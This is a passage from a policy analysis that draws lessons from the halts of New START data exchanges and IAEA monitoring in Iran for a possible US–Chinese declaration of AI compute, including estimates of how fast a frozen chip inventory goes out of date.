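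Mayhew and colleagues recount that the United States never ratified SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting missile launchers and bombers, because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Each side still agreed to observe the treaty's limits as long as the other did, and the arrangement lasted until the mid-1980s. In 2023 Russia and the United States likewise said they would keep to New START's limits after they stopped exchanging data. Limits that each side can mostly monitor by satellite seem to survive a crisis better than duties that need the other side's cooperation, and a compute declaration would consist almost entirely of such duties.

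Reciprocity explains only why the American data stopped, since Russia was the first to refuse inspections, meetings and notices. The United States sent notices for three months without getting any back and offered to reverse its countermeasures, but Russia did not resume the exchanges. Few governments would keep describing their chips to a rival that had stopped describing its own, so if one side stopped, the other would probably stop within months.

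The treaty's end date can't explain Russia's suspension, which came three years earlier. It may have made suspending easier, since Russia was giving up only three more years of American data, but there is no evidence that Moscow reasoned this way. The date mattered much more in 2026, when the treaty allowed no further extension. In the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), Edward Ifft sees little evidence that either government made much effort during the five-year extension.

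The gaps in the treaty's coverage also mattered mostly at the end. Both governments extended it in 2021 knowing that it left out Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's arsenal. Putin complained in 2023 about the French and British arsenals, which the treaty had never covered either.

By February 2026, the absence of other countries from the treaty had become an obstacle to replacing it. The day after it expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that arms control "can no longer be a bilateral issue". The European Leadership Network article adds that Russia wants Britain and France to take part in the talks.

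The war is therefore the best explanation for the halt, while the treaty's end date and the countries it left out help explain why nothing replaced it. If a conflict halted a US–Chinese compute declaration, it would most likely be over Taiwan, the issue over which China broke off nuclear talks in 2023. A declaration limited to military compute would also have gaps from the start, because each side could object that it left out the other's commercial chips or the chips of the other's allies.

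### The gap between the treaties

The exchange had stopped once before and later resumed. START expired on 5 December 2009 while negotiators were still working on New START, and for fourteen months neither side could inspect the other's strategic weapons under a treaty. Michael Elliott, who represented the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in those talks, says in Dumbacher's *Nukes Without Limits* (2026) that earlier agreements had given intelligence agencies confidence in their estimates. He says the estimates become less precise without inspections.

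The recovery was quick once New START took effect in February 2011, and each side used all 18 of its inspections that year. But conditions were unusually good. The Obama administration wanted better relations with Russia, experienced inspectors were still available, and most missiles were where they had been in 2009. Obama and Medvedev also signed the treaty only four months into the 14-month gap. The two legislatures spent most of the other ten months considering it.

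Restarting would be harder now. By December 2026, no inspector had made a New START visit for more than six and a half years. Elliott said that experienced people had always taught the next generation and that this had now stopped, though governments could rebuild the practice. Ifft suggests that the two sides could exchange some of the old data while they negotiate, to discourage worst-case planning, but neither government has agreed to do so.

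The lapse of 2009 to 2011 shows that a data exchange can resume when both governments want it to. It is weak evidence that an exchange would resume after one government chose to halt it. If a compute declaration stopped in its first years, there would also be few experienced inspectors to help restart it.

### How quickly would a frozen list of chips go out of date?

Missile forces change slowly. Between September 2022 and March 2023 the American total of deployed missiles and bombers rose from 659 to 662, and the total of deployed warheads fell from 1,420 to 1,419. By contrast, Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a declaration that nobody had updated for three years would cover at most

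1 ÷ 2.6<sup>3</sup> ≈ 5.7 percent

of the present stock. The table gives the share for other periods. For comparison, its last column assumes that Russia replaces six or seven missiles a year in a force of 540 missiles and bombers, about the rate at which it was adding missiles when New START was new.

| Time since the last update | Computing power still covered | Missiles and bombers still covered |
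|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 99% |
| 1 year | 38% | 99% |
| 14 months (the gap between the treaties) | 33% | 99% |
| 3 years | 6% | 96% |

A direct count gives an even lower share for chips. Epoch AI's quarterly sales figures add up to about 1.57 million H100-equivalents sold in 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million, after the stock tripled that year. If the stock then grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would now be about 52 million, and chips sold by the end of 2023 would make up 3 percent of it. The early figures cover only Nvidia and Google, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. A declaration frozen three years ago would therefore cover roughly 3 to 6 percent of today's computing power.

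An old list covers a larger share of the total if governments count chips instead of computing power. The same sales figures include about 3.2 million chips up to the end of 2023. That was 16 percent of the roughly 20 million chips the largest designers had shipped by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The older chips made up only 8 percent of the computing power at that date, because newer chips are faster.

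These are world figures, and armed forces may buy chips more slowly than cloud companies. If a military stock grew 50 percent a year, a three-year-old list would still cover 30 percent of it. Growth could also slow for all buyers. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

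A rival would also have to guess how fast the unseen stock had grown. Suppose a ministry had declared 50,000 standard chips before it stopped reporting. After three years, it would have 400,000 if its stock had doubled every year, or 1.35 million if it had tripled every year. Elliott expects commanders who receive wider estimates to "probably ask for more stuff", and a range this wide would give them reason to.

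The number of launchers constrains how wrong an estimate of a missile force can be. Almost two years after Russia stopped sending data, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, because a large force needs silos, submarines and trucks, which satellites can see. AI chips need only a building with enough power and cooling, and some of those buildings look ordinary.

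A list of sites would also go out of date. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data center in the world in August 2024 was Google's at Papillion, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the record has since doubled every seven months. Huawei's Horinger site, with 81,000, is now only 7 percent of the size of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 therefore has almost 1.2 million, about 14 times as many as any site on a list from August 2024 would have had.

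### Would automatic monitoring have lasted longer than visits?

The pandemic stopped New START's inspections because inspectors had to travel. Automatic monitoring by cameras and meters already in place would probably have continued through 2020, and Russia would then have had to stop a working system in 2022 instead of refusing to restart a paused one. Iran's treatment of IAEA cameras shows what happens to such a system when a government decides to stop it.

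Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the IAEA installed cameras and other equipment to monitor compliance. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began dropping its commitments in stages in 2019. In February 2021 Iran ended the agreement's extra monitoring but let the equipment keep recording, with the data under seal in Iran. The IAEA hoped to read the data if Iran returned to the agreement, and so preserve what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that means inspectors don't have to establish the whole inventory again.

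IAEA staff still had to visit every three months to service the equipment. In June 2021, an incident at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. Iran did not allow replacement cameras there until December. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (9 June 2022) says the agency could not be certain that the workshop had made nothing in between.

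According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's governing board censured Iran in June 2022, and Iran retaliated by disconnecting cameras. On 8 June Iran asked the IAEA to remove the equipment. By 11 June the agency had removed 27 cameras, a device that measured uranium enrichment and another that measured heavy-water production. The IAEA thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if it could reinstall everything within three or four weeks.

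Iran did not allow this. In a September report under the same title, the IAEA said that recovering from a gap of more than 12 weeks would require Iran to hand over all its records and inspectors to check them and confirm that the sealed data were complete and accurate. Even if that succeeded, the IAEA expected "considerable challenges" in confirming Iran's stocks of centrifuges and heavy water.

Meanwhile, inspectors still regularly entered Iran's enrichment plants that summer, checked which centrifuges were running and measured enriched uranium after it left the machines. These visits had a different legal basis, Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The removal did not include about 40 cameras covered by that agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. In this case visits outlasted much of the automatic equipment,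 so the legal basis seems to have mattered more than the technology.

Automatic monitoring would therefore have helped New START in 2020 but probably not in 2023, when Russia stopped on purpose. A site's owner can disconnect a monitoring device just as it can refuse inspectors. Monitoring data would still be more useful if it were stored outside the monitored country. The IAEA could not read the recordings made after February 2021 because they stayed in Iran. If a data center instead sent its chip inventory to the other government every night, that government would keep every inventory sent before a halt. With only six-monthly updates, its list could already be missing 38 percent of the computing power on the day the exchange stopped.

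### Would other rules have helped in 2023?

Some of New START's duties would probably have survived if they had been in separate agreements. Dumbacher notes that the United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, which they do under the 1988 agreement. If a separate agreement had covered the six-monthly totals, Russia would have had to end that one as well to stop sharing them. It might have done so, because data on missile numbers are less urgent than launch notices. Separation would have helped more in 2026, when the ban on interfering with satellites expired along with New START. Analysts may now be quicker to interpret a satellite fault as the start of an attack.

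The Iranian case also shows a drawback of splitting commitments between agreements. Iran justified removing the equipment by saying that it went beyond Iran's safeguards commitments, so the split made it easier for Iran to choose what to drop. Governments could put military compute totals in one agreement and inspections in another, but they should expect the inspections to end first.

More parties to New START would have done little in 2023, because no third member could have supplied Russia's figures. The agreement with Iran had several parties, and IAEA monitoring continued for almost three years after the United States left, but the monitored activity was in Iran and so was still there to monitor. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and China has the next largest known share, so a compute agreement would lose most of its value if either left. Adding members also makes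 an agreement harder to reach, and Dumbacher warns that insisting on including China could be a "poison pill" for a deal with Moscow.

A limit on exemptions would have let the United States act sooner, though Russia would probably still have kept inspectors out. Russia exempted all its facilities in August 2022, and the United States did not tell Congress of a violation until the end of January 2023. If the treaty had let a party exempt only a tenth of its facilities, Russia would have been in clear breach from the first day. A delay from August to the end of January would matter more with chips, because a stock growing 2.6-fold a year would increase by more than half in that time.

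Agreed rules for suspension would have had a better chance of preserving some data. If New START had required three months' notice for a suspension, as it did for a withdrawal, Russia would still have had to send the United States a full set of data on 30 March 2023 and notifications until late May. A suspension clause could also have kept some duties in force during a suspension, such as exchanging the main totals.

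Russia might have ignored a suspension clause, and it did not publish its own totals after the United States did so in May. Still, it kept observing the weapons limits and sending launch notices, so it seems to have wanted only a partial break. A suspension clause could also make suspending look more respectable. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, told Dumbacher that a formal agreement creates an understanding that deviations matter. Negotiators would have to allow a pause without losing that understanding.

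New START's terms allowed an extension without another vote in the US Senate, which kept it from expiring in 2021. This made no difference in 2023, when the treaty had three years left. Such a rule also helps only if both governments want to use it. START let the parties extend it for five years at a time, but they let it expire in 2009 while they negotiated its replacement. A further extension option would probably not have been enough to keep New START in force in 2026 either, because the Trump administration had not accepted even an informal extra year. A compute agreement could renew itself every five years unless a party objected, so that a government would have to act to end it.

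### What would a rival still know after a halt?

A government that stops an exchange can't take back what it has already sent. But knowledge of where weapons are based has lasted much better than knowledge of how many warheads they carry. The United States still has Russia's old notices and the locations of its silos and submarine bases, and analysts can use them to interpret new satellite images. According to NTI, however, the State Department said in three reports in a row that the United States could not confirm Russia's compliance with the warhead limit.

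With compute, a rival would likewise still know where the data centers are and roughly how much power they can use. Outsiders could update part of this using satellite images and permits, as Epoch AI's *AI data centers* did for an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The old chip list would also still be mostly true. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, but they would be a small part of the total.

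A government might therefore refuse to declare anything, because a declaration would reveal its sites permanently in return for reassurance that could end at any time. Iran is the strongest evidence for this worry. It has not let inspectors return to any of the nuclear facilities that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had still not admitted inspectors in November 2026. The safeguards agreement that kept visits going in 2022 did not restore them after the bombing.

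Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that attacks hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reports that in November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats. The attackers had their own intelligence, so it is unclear whether Iran's declarations helped them choose targets. Even so, the possibility may be enough to deter a defense ministry from declaring its data centers.

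The United States and Russia gave each other the coordinates of their missile bases for 27 years despite the same danger. Each could retaliate against an attack, and satellites had already found most of the sites. The United States and China would be in a similar position with large data centers, which are hard to hide. A weaker state would have more to fear, and any state would be reluctant to reveal a small site its rival had not found.

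Governments could limit the exposure by first exchanging the information that goes out of date fastest. Chip totals lose most of their value to both enemies and inspectors within a year or two. The coordinates of a hidden site stay useful as long as the building stands, so governments could share them last, after the exchange had worked for several years. Until then, inspectors could not visit those sites, and the other side could check the totals only against its own intelligence and outside estimates of chip production.
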